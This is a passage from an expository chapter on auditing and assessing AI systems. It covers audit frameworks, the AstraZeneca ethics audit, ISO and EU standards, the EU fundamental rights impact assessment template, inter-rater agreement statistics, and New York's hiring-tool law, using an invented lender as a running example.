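The likelihood estimate is weaker because it depends on how often failures occur in adversarial tests, which auditors design to provoke failures. If the lender's auditors picked 50 difficult applications and the model got 10 wrong, the 20% failure rate would be a poor estimate of the rate for other applicants. The auditors should use adversarial tests to find failures and a random sample to estimate how common they are.

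Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write any required documents that the product team hasn't written. This is practical, but the auditors then have to assess their own work, so a colleague should check those parts. The procedure also doesn't cover how a company chooses which systems to audit, so a company could follow it correctly for a photo booth and never apply it to riskier products.

Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike AI development, which is usually fast. Their two example products are hypothetical, so the paper shows what a complete audit file would look like but doesn't test whether companies can produce one.

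### Ethics-based auditing and capAI

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. They say "ethics-based" because the principles are the baseline, and because "ethical auditing" could suggest only that the auditors behave ethically. The audit covers what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties.

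Existing frameworks largely share an eight-step procedure. The organisation describes the system's purpose, sets verifiable criteria, and discloses the data and the parties involved. It then assesses the effects on people, asks whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, and determines how reliable, safe and transparent the system is. Finally, it documents the results and repeats the evaluation periodically. Management stays responsible for the system throughout, while the auditor verifies management's claims and checks that the documentation is sufficient to answer questions from an authority or an applicant.

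An organisation may choose its own principles. Mökander and colleagues think it matters less which definition of fairness an organisation applies than whether it publicly states and justifies its choice. This freedom makes audits possible where people disagree about ethics, but it also leaves room for convenient choices, which they call "ethics shopping". Readers of such an audit therefore have to judge the organisation's chosen principles and definitions as well as the audit's result.

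The EU AI Act supplies a baseline that companies can't choose. In 2022, Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues published capAI, a procedure for checking a system against the draft Act. It produces three documents for different readers:

- The internal review protocol follows the system from design through development, evaluation and operation to retirement. It is the company's own record of its checks.
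- The summary datasheet contains the information that the draft Act required for a public EU database of high-risk systems.
- The external scorecard gives customers and the public a short account of the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

For the lender, the protocol might contain the log of second looks, the datasheet would state that the system scores applicants for credit, and the scorecard would name the fairness measure. A refused applicant would see the scorecard but not the log, so the scorecard's credibility depends on the credibility of whoever has compared it with the protocol. A company that still uses capAI has to update it because the final Act differs from the draft.

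### The AstraZeneca audit

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. They joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

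In November 2020 the company published principles under five headings: private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document then broke each principle into more concrete statements. An online playbook gave developers guidance, a new board reviewed high-risk uses, and an internal service offered advice. Some statements remained vague. Under fairness, for example, the company would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", which doesn't specify who the datasets must include.

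AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit in the last quarter of 2021, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. The firm examined the company's overall governance and then looked at selected AI projects in depth. It interviewed managers and developers and reviewed sample documents, but it didn't examine code or datasets in detail or test any model's outputs. One interviewee objected that they didn't see "what this has to do with AI."

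AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles covered. The internal audit department feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to long-established methods. The company settled this with a list of examples. A standard statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that helped assign patients to arms of a clinical trial was in scope. This sensibly avoided a dispute about definitions, but it didn't produce a full inventory of systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to select projects for the in-depth reviews, as if the lender's credit team chose which log entries the auditor read.

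AstraZeneca's business areas also worked independently and understood risk differently. Researchers who handled patient data thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of financial and contractual risks. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedure everywhere to check legal compliance, and local procedures for open-ended questions about what could go wrong. The local procedures would still need a common definition of harm, or a "low" risk in sales could mean only that the company is unlikely to lose money.

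The auditors asked how developers had collected and cleaned the training data, but for systems bought from other companies, neither they nor AstraZeneca had full access to this information. One employee had asked an outside partner for the data without success. Mökander and Floridi want companies to include their ethical requirements in purchasing rules and contracts. Otherwise, a company might move its most sensitive projects to suppliers that nobody audits. The lender would face the same problem if it bought its scoring model, so it should secure the auditor's access before signing the contract.

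AstraZeneca took more than six months to formulate its AI ethics principles and another year to embed them across the business, and parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document when the audit began. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures. Some employees worried that the company was preparing for the audit itself and forgetting what the audit was for.

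The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is fair, and avoided yes/no checklists. One auditor said the richest information came from follow-up questions. Mökander and Floridi concluded that metrics are more useful for prompting ethical discussion than for deciding whether a system is ethical. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

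The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, or three to four people working full-time. Another four full-time staff had coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. For comparison, Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate that certifying one system under the AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or about 10–14% of its development cost. Critics considered the estimate too low.

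The study is strong evidence about the obstacles inside one company. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties in ethics audits resemble ordinary problems of corporate governance. That may be true, but this audit included no technical tests, so it couldn't have revealed many technical difficulties. They also didn't measure whether any AI system treated people better afterwards. The audit was meant for the company's own decision-makers, so a patient would have learned little from it.

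### International and European standards

AstraZeneca's baseline was its own principles, so the result is hard to compare with another company's. A common standard would make comparison easier. Three standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover different parts of the problem.

| Standard | What it contains | What it contributes to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for managing AI within an organisation, including risk assessments, impact assessments and internal audits | Criteria for the process |
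| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on carrying out and documenting an AI system's impact assessment | Evidence that others can follow |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | Competent and impartial auditors |

An outside body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation compares its own measures with a list of controls in the standard and justifies any it leaves out. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the scoring model. The standard sets no limit on the gap between groups A and B, so a lender with a large gap could be certified if it assessed the gap, assigned responsibility for it and followed its own rules.

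ISO/IEC 42005 deals more directly with individual systems, but it is guidance and contains no requirements to certify against. A supervisor could still ask the lender to follow it, which would make the lender's impact assessment easier to compare with another company's.

The EU is preparing its own standards because an ISO certificate doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards on subjects including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and quality management. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This gives companies a strong reason to use the standards, and it gives the people who write them considerable influence over what counts as acceptable.

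The process for writing these standards has drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up the matter with the Commission on 27 November. Transparency matters here because a standard could settle value judgements, such as how an auditor should measure bias, and present them as technical details. If outsiders can't see who argued for which wording, they can check a lender against the standard but can't easily challenge the standard itself.

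### The Commission's draft questionnaire

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Its AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). An explanatory notice covers which deployers must carry out the assessment, when they must do it and how it relates to the provider's duties.

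ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked for public consultation on the template and for guidance on conducting the assessments. The Commission is now doing some of both. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test it on one of their own systems, and the AI Office may choose among them to balance uses, company sizes and countries.

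Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This gives the assessment a fixed structure and a recipient with legal powers. Whether the authority can check the answers depends on how deployers write them. The table shows two invented sets of answers from the lender.

| Part of Article 27(1) | Hard to check | Easier to check |
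|---|---|---|
| How the deployer uses the system | "To support credit decisions" | The model flags applicants, and staff review those who accept the second look |
| Period and frequency | "Continuously" | About 20,000 applications a year, with a full review every January |
| People affected | "Loan applicants" | All applicants, including about 200 a year who share a name and date of birth with someone else |
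| Specific harms | "Possible bias" | Before the second look, the model wrongly flags 12% of reliable borrowers in group A and 31% in group B |
| Human oversight | "A human is in the loop" | Trained staff can overturn any flag, and a log shows how often they do |
| Response if harm occurs | "Appropriate measures" | A complaints office corrects mix-ups within five working days and reports the number to the board |

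Both columns have an answer for every part of the form. An inspector could check most answers in the right-hand column against the lender's records, but would have to ask what those in the left-hand column mean. The template would be more useful if it included a field for the document or dataset supporting each answer.

Deployers must also update the information when it changes. If the lender starts buying its scores from another company in 2029, several answers will be out of date. The lender should keep the old version too, because an auditor who investigates a refusal from 2028 needs to know what the lender believed at the time.

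### Can a form replace the analysis?

Mantelero objects to assessments that consist only of a questionnaire, and even more to automating them, because they leave out the context in which people use a system. Two lenders using the same model might give the same answers to a questionnaire, even though a wrongful refusal does far more damage in a remote town with no other lender than in a city with ten.

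Mantelero accepts questionnaires for planning an assessment and setting its scope. His note for EU-funded researchers contains two, but places them within a wider method with a worked case study. His objection is therefore to treating the completed form as the whole assessment.

Simple forms are practical for small lenders, few of which could spend 2,000 hours on an assessment, as AstraZeneca did on its audit. With a common form, a supervisor can also see which answers are missing and compare lenders on the same points. Raji and colleagues note that checklists have improved safety in aerospace, but warn against applying them blindly. They recommend that engineers describe how they assess a risk instead of answering yes or no.

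A supervisor could get most of the benefit of both approaches by using the forms to decide where to look more closely. Suppose it receives 500 forms and spends an hour on each. It then picks 25 lenders, some because of worrying answers and some at random, and spends 40 hours questioning each one and checking its records. This would take 1,500 hours in total, less than the single audit at AstraZeneca. The random choices matter because a lender with a bad model might otherwise escape closer review if its form raised no concerns.

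After adopting the template, the Commission will turn it into an online tool that deployers can fill in easily. The tool could make assessments easier to audit by requiring a source for every figure and flagging answers that contradict each other. But if it offered stock answers for common systems, hundreds of lenders could submit the same paragraph on human oversight, and the authority could not tell from the forms which of them had ever overturned a refusal.

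## Whether assessments are consistent and change what organisations do

An auditor who can trace every figure in the lender's assessment still doesn't know whether another assessor would have reached the same figures. If a system's risk level depends on who scored it, the level is a weak basis for legal duties. The file also doesn't show whether any applicant is better off because of the assessment, which has no practical effect if the lender keeps using the same model in the same way.

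### How to measure agreement

Suppose two assessors at the lender each sort the same 100 possible harms into "acceptable" and "not acceptable", and agree on 86 of them. That sounds good. But if each of them calls 90 harms acceptable, they would agree on about 82 even if they chose the 90 at random, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

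A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. If each assessor had called only half the harms acceptable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86 matches would give a kappa of 0.72.

Researchers also use two measures related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two raters and missing answers, and a common rule of thumb is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from the raters or error. An ICC below 0.40 usually counts as poor.

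A low agreement coefficient doesn't always mean that people disagree much, so readers also need to see how often each answer was given. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), experts checked facts that a software tool had extracted from the documents of two AI systems. They said the fact was right 62 times out of 72, yet the coefficient, alpha, was −0.03. With so many yes answers, chance alone would produce high agreement, and the experts did no better than that because their few doubts didn't cluster on the same facts.

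### Sorting systems into the AI Act's categories

The five experts in that study also gave their own view of each system's risk level under the AI Act. All five considered a hiring tool high-risk. Three said the other system was high-risk, one said it was prohibited and one couldn't tell. Two of them commented that the documents didn't contain enough information to apply the rule on biometric categorisation, which determined that system's risk level. A provider that hired one of these experts could therefore have been given a list of duties, told that the system was banned or asked for more information.

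Most companies will start by having their own staff assess the risk of AI systems. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 practitioners at a global company with more than 100,000 employees. They built an online questionnaire that leads the user to a risk category, and two legal experts checked its logic. Eleven of the practitioners used it to classify a system from their own work while researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone.

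Ten of the eleven observed participants later answered a survey, and half of them agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool by themselves. The researchers had sometimes explained a question when asked, so some of this confidence may have come from help that a self-service tool wouldn't provide. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the one about whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside body to check it. The AI Act lists 20 such laws, and few engineers know them in detail.

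These figures describe how people felt, and a confident person can be wrong. In the observed sessions, several participants who were asked about banned practices considered how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues report that this often led to the wrong category. They also warn that an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law may apply that definition without noticing that the AI Act's is different. That engineer would have no reason to feel unsure or ask for help. Only six of the 67 clicked the button to contact an expert, although the group rated having one available very highly.

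An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues tested whether people without legal training could classify systems correctly using a decision tree based on the AI Act's rules. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the result as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible, but the study used a draft of the Act that lawmakers later changed, so it doesn't provide an error rate for the current law. Trials of other tools have looked more at use than at correctness. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) tested an AI Act toolkit with groups of 3, 17 and 54 people to see whether it was usable, acceptable and suited to real development work.

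A better test would give 50 practitioners the same 20 invented systems, with lawyers deciding the right answers beforehand. The lawyers would probably disagree about a few systems. The study should report those separately, because a practitioner can hardly be wrong about a case when the lawyers themselves disagree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Rating harm depends more on the rater's own judgement than does classification under the Act, which is at least partly a matter of reading a law. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked separately, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. These included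 the severity of potential harm, its likelihood, empathy, and how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI system.

The three psychiatrists' ratings agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for the limits of AI to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood. For all ratings together it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to 0.525, which counts as fair.

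The raters disagreed most where a bad answer could do the most damage. Their ratings typically lay about 0.60 points from the average of the three for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for answers that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between the suicide and ADHD figures is small on a five-point scale, but the researchers' tests suggest it wasn't due to chance.

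In interviews, the three experts described different ideas of a good answer. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly accepted those that couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and never look for help again. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the model can't see, and wanted each answer to state that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Few answers did, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 on the factor about limits. That included 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4 on that factor.

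The low agreement could partly be a statistical effect. If the models' answers were much alike, the ICC would be low even among raters with similar views, because there was little real variation to detect. But that doesn't explain why Expert A's average on the limits of AI was 1.7 points above Expert C's on a four-point scale. The study also had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States, who can't represent the profession. Each rated every answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would have been a month later. Jafari and colleagues present the study only as proof that such disagreement can happen, and the results support that claim well.

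The ratings for severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, close to the maximum of 1. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of how dangerous an answer was and expressed it twice. A risk matrix is meant to combine two separate pieces of information. If the lender's assessors work the same way as the psychiatrists, combining their two scores adds little to asking them once how worried they are. Having different people rate severity and likelihood, or taking likelihood from the lender's records, would help keep the two scores separate.

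### Why security assessors agree more

Assessors often agree more in computer security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors score 15 security measures in each of two open-source projects, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Both could look only at specified files in a fixed version of the software. They gave identical scores in 18 of the 30 cases and differed by no more than one level in 29.

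Chance would have produced identical scores about 32% of the time, so the observed 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.41. This unweighted kappa treats every difference as complete disagreement. A linearly weighted kappa counts a one-level difference as a third of the largest possible difference, and rises to 0.58. A quadratically weighted kappa counts it as a ninth, and rises to 0.73. The appropriate version depends on how the scores are used. If a one-level difference only changes the order in which the lender tackles its harms, a weighted kappa is reasonable. In Canada's scheme, a one-level difference is a serious disagreement when it determines whether a human has to make the final decision.

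*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement. It studied a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a person's behalf. Eight raters from universities and companies assessed 25 threats between them, each rating 15. For each threat, they answered 21 narrow questions, such as which kinds of harm it could cause and whether the attack involves several agents, rather than choosing a severity level. The researchers then used the answers to calculate a score from 0 to 10 and converted it into a band such as "medium" or "high".

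| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety of mental health answers, three raters | ICC 0.269, alpha 0.147 over all factors |
| Huang and colleagues | Security measures visible in project files, two raters | 60% identical, kappa 0.41 to 0.73 |
| Aviv and colleagues | Security threats to a payment protocol, eight raters | 92% identical bands, alpha 0.80 |

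The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different scales and statistics. The alpha for the payment threats is also uncertain (0.52 to 0.98). Even so, the gap between 0.15 and 0.80 is too large to be due to differences in method alone.

The subject is probably only part of the reason. Both security studies narrowed the questions, and one restricted the evidence to named files. In the payment study, the calculation also hid some disagreement, because the "medium" band runs from 4.0 to 6.9 and two raters' answers could lead to scores almost three points apart but still produce the same band.

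This kind of consistency doesn't show that the result is right. The payment formula averages a conventional security score and a score for risks specific to AI agents, then adjusts the average slightly. Everyone who uses the formula therefore adopts its decision to weight the two scores equally. Multiplying ranks is also repeatable, but it can put harms in the wrong order every time.

The lender can get the same high agreement on narrow questions. Any two auditors who read its log will agree on whether the lender offered 98% of flagged applicants in group B a second look within two working days, but they may disagree on whether 98% is good enough. The first question is easy because somebody already made that ethical judgement when setting the threshold.

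### Error or moral difference?

How a method should handle disagreement depends on the cause, which an average hides. Suppose two of the lender's assessors rate the severity of a wrongful refusal as "medium" and "very high". They may have different facts. For example, the first assessor may not know that some applicants need a car to keep their job. Such differences partly explain the split over biometric categorisation and the disagreements between the two security assessors. The security assessors disagreed mainly where a project's documents described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no file proved that anyone enforced it. The remedy is to get the missing evidence or agree on a rule for doing without it. Huang and colleagues had both assessors look again, and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous.

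Assessors may also disagree because one has misread the question, as the practitioners who thought about misuse did. Clearer wording and worked examples should reduce such errors. This is the only kind of disagreement that training can properly resolve.

The last possibility is that both know the facts and understand the question, but one thinks a lost job is a tragedy the lender must answer for and the other thinks it is an ordinary risk of borrowing. More training might make them agree, but only by wearing one of them down. Jafari and colleagues argue against longer practice sessions for their psychiatrists because people who discuss their ratings for long enough may end up measuring the group's opinion. They also doubt that there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover. Expert B similarly said that no blood test can show whether a response is good.

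They may be too pessimistic about the rating scale, though. The dispute between Experts A and C seems to arise partly because one question combined whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, which is a fact, with whether it must, which is a policy choice. The three psychiatrists would surely have agreed on the fact almost every time. Separating the two questions wouldn't settle the moral disagreement, but it would put it in one rule that people can see and argue about, instead of in 360 individual scores. The AI Ethics Impact Group similarly separates a measurement from the judgement of what counts as a good result.

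A simple procedure can handle most disagreements between assessors. The assessors rate separately and write one sentence of reasons for each rating. Where they differ by more than one level, they exchange reasons and any evidence, then rate again. If the gap closes, it probably came from facts or wording. If it remains, they record both ratings with their reasons instead of an average, since averaging a 2 and a 4 would give a 3 that neither assessor believes. The decision then goes to someone with the authority to make it.

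Jafari and colleagues would go further and treat strong disagreement as a reason for more caution or human review. This seems right for grave harms, but it means more reviews. If three assessors each independently flag 10% of harms, and one flag is enough to require a review, the lender must review about 27% of harms. It could limit the rule to harms that at least one assessor considers very severe.

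High agreement between raters can also be misleading. Three managers who have never been refused a loan may all rate a refusal as a minor nuisance. A consistency check among people with the same background can't detect a mistake they all share, so at least one rater should come from outside the group that built the system.

### Choosing the convenient reading

Assessors may have a reason to prefer one answer. Under the AI Act, duties increase with the risk level, so a provider saves money if its system is placed in a lower one. The provider can pick the interpretation that suits it without making any false statement, which is the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. For example, it could claim the exemption in Article 6(3) by describing a tool that summarises evidence for a judge as mere preparation for a human decision, even if the judge reads only the summary.

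A few harmless-looking choices can be enough. Suppose the lender has promised to stay below 100 wrongful refusals a year. It examines 300 of its 20,000 applications and finds three wrongful refusals, two of which it corrected within a month.

| What the lender counts | Rate seen in the sample | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrongful refusal (3 in 300) | 200 a year | About 510 a year |
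| Only those still uncorrected after a month (1 in 300) | 67 a year | About 310 a year |

The lender keeps its promise under only one of the four readings, and it could credibly defend choosing that one. An outsider who sees "67 a year, within the limit" cannot know that the other three existed. This is why Gasiola and colleagues want estimates under several readings. Fixing the reading before collecting the data would also work, and would be easier to enforce.

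The warning is based on incentives, not on documented cases of companies doing this. A supervisor with many assessments could look for signs of it. If 60 lenders reported between 90 and 99 wrongful refusals a year and only 10 reported between 100 and 109, that bunching just below the limit of 100 would be suspicious. But some lenders may have worked hard to bring their wrongful refusals under 100, so the supervisor would have to recount the cases at a few of them to check whether the reported figures were right.

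### Who does the assessing

Risk hacking is easiest when nobody else checks the work. *Putting AI ethics to work* covered 39 practical tools from 2016 to 2020, and nearly all were for self-assessment. Only five involved any outside scrutiny, such as certification against a standard or a public register. The review dates from before the AI Act, when organisations used such tools voluntarily, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But the Act still leaves organisations to do much of the assessing themselves, including the fundamental rights impact assessment.

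Sixteen of the tools in the review were impact assessments. All of them used a checklist or questionnaire, but only one called for a baseline study, which records conditions before the system is introduced, and none measured change afterwards. Environmental assessments routinely include a baseline. Without one, even a carefully completed questionnaire can't show a system's effect. For example, a lender that never recorded how often its loan officers wrongly refused people can't show whether its model does better or worse.

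*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers of large general-purpose models published at release, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

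That contrast is weaker evidence against developers than it seems, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject. A study of bias would therefore cover bias in detail, whereas a release report covers everything about a model. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is, not how good it is. The decline in reporting within companies is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported thoroughly on bias for its early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one in the study. Developers also mostly stopped reporting environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023, although they had shown that they could do it.

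The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help a product, affect business figures "or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company now played down bias because of the political climate. Outsiders can fill some of the gap by testing a model for bias themselves, but they can't find out what a company paid its data labellers or how much electricity it used unless the company tells them.

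### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of whether regulation makes companies act. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law, has no such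 tool, or has convinced itself that its tool isn't covered. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and in US employment cases a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign. (Version 1 of the lender's model approved 58% of group B and 74% of group A, a ratio of 0.78.) Most hiring tools in New York may treat groups fairly equally. The published audits may also overrepresent good results, because employers with worse ones had a reason to conclude that the law didn't cover them.

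The city's enforcement didn't correct for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the 17 might turn out not to be violations, but the two public bodies were also strikingly inconsistent in applying the same short law.

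Local Law 144 therefore provides little evidence on whether bias audits improve hiring tools, because so few employers visibly had one. It shows that a duty to assess can have little effect when the organisation decides whether the duty applies and the authority rarely checks. Article 6(3) of the AI Act could have the same weakness. Credit scoring is less exposed to it because that article's exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

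### Reflection and records

Supporters of assessment can reply that most of an assessment's value lies in making people think about harm before it happens and in leaving a record that others can use later, so it doesn't need to produce the one correct score.

Some evidence supports the claim that assessments prompt reflection. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit led managers to discuss the company's principles with their teams. An assessment using the Swedish method DRESS-eAI ended with changes to case workers' screens. In the practitioner study, people were more confident in their answers when they had a clear description of their system's purpose and users. They also valued learning whether the Act covered their system, because this could influence future products. The brainstorming experiment is weaker support. An AI assistant helped teams list more countermeasures, but the experiment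 didn't track whether any were used in a product.

These studies are evidence that people talked, planned or changed a procedure. They cover only a few organisations, and most of the evidence comes from researchers who had helped to design the method or worked closely with the company. None of the studies measured whether fewer people came to harm. The assessments may still have prevented some harm, but this is hard to measure because harm is rare in many systems and slow to appear, and a company can't count harms that didn't happen.

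The case for keeping a record is stronger, and some of the evidence comes from New York. The students could count audits only because the law required employers to publish them, and the Comptroller could compare two sets of findings because the department had kept its own. In the practitioner study, people also liked being able to explain their answers in a free-text box. Those explanations didn't affect the category, but they would let a later reader see where an assessor had hesitated. But a record helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it, so a file that stays inside the lender doesn't protect applicants.

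Better scores are weak evidence of less harm. Huang and colleagues recalculated the ratings of five open-source projects as if each had fully adopted a package of up to eight security measures. The total risk score fell by 7% to 18%. The score for the most feasible attack didn't change in any of the five, because it depended on measures outside the package. A lender could likewise improve a dozen minor ratings without addressing its worst problem, so it should report the worst rating next to any total.

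The new EU duties offer a chance to learn more, because lenders won't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment until December 2027, which leaves time to record a baseline. Comparing each lender before and after wouldn't separate the assessment's effect from those of changes in interest rates, software and public attention, so a comparison group would help. For example, the supervisor could randomly choose 20 of 40 volunteer lenders to do the assessment a year early. Auditors who didn't know which lenders had been chosen could then recheck a random sample of refusals from all 40.

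| Share of refusals that the auditors find unjustified | Before | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lenders that did the assessment early | 10% | 6% |
| 20 lenders that hadn't done it yet | 10% | 9% |

In this invented result, the assessed lenders improved by four percentage points, of which one would have come anyway and three would be due to the assessment. For a lender that refuses 7,000 people a year, that is 210 fewer unjustified refusals, which the supervisor could weigh against the hours the assessment took. If both groups had ended at 9%, the supervisor would know that the form needed changing before thousands of deployers had to fill it in.
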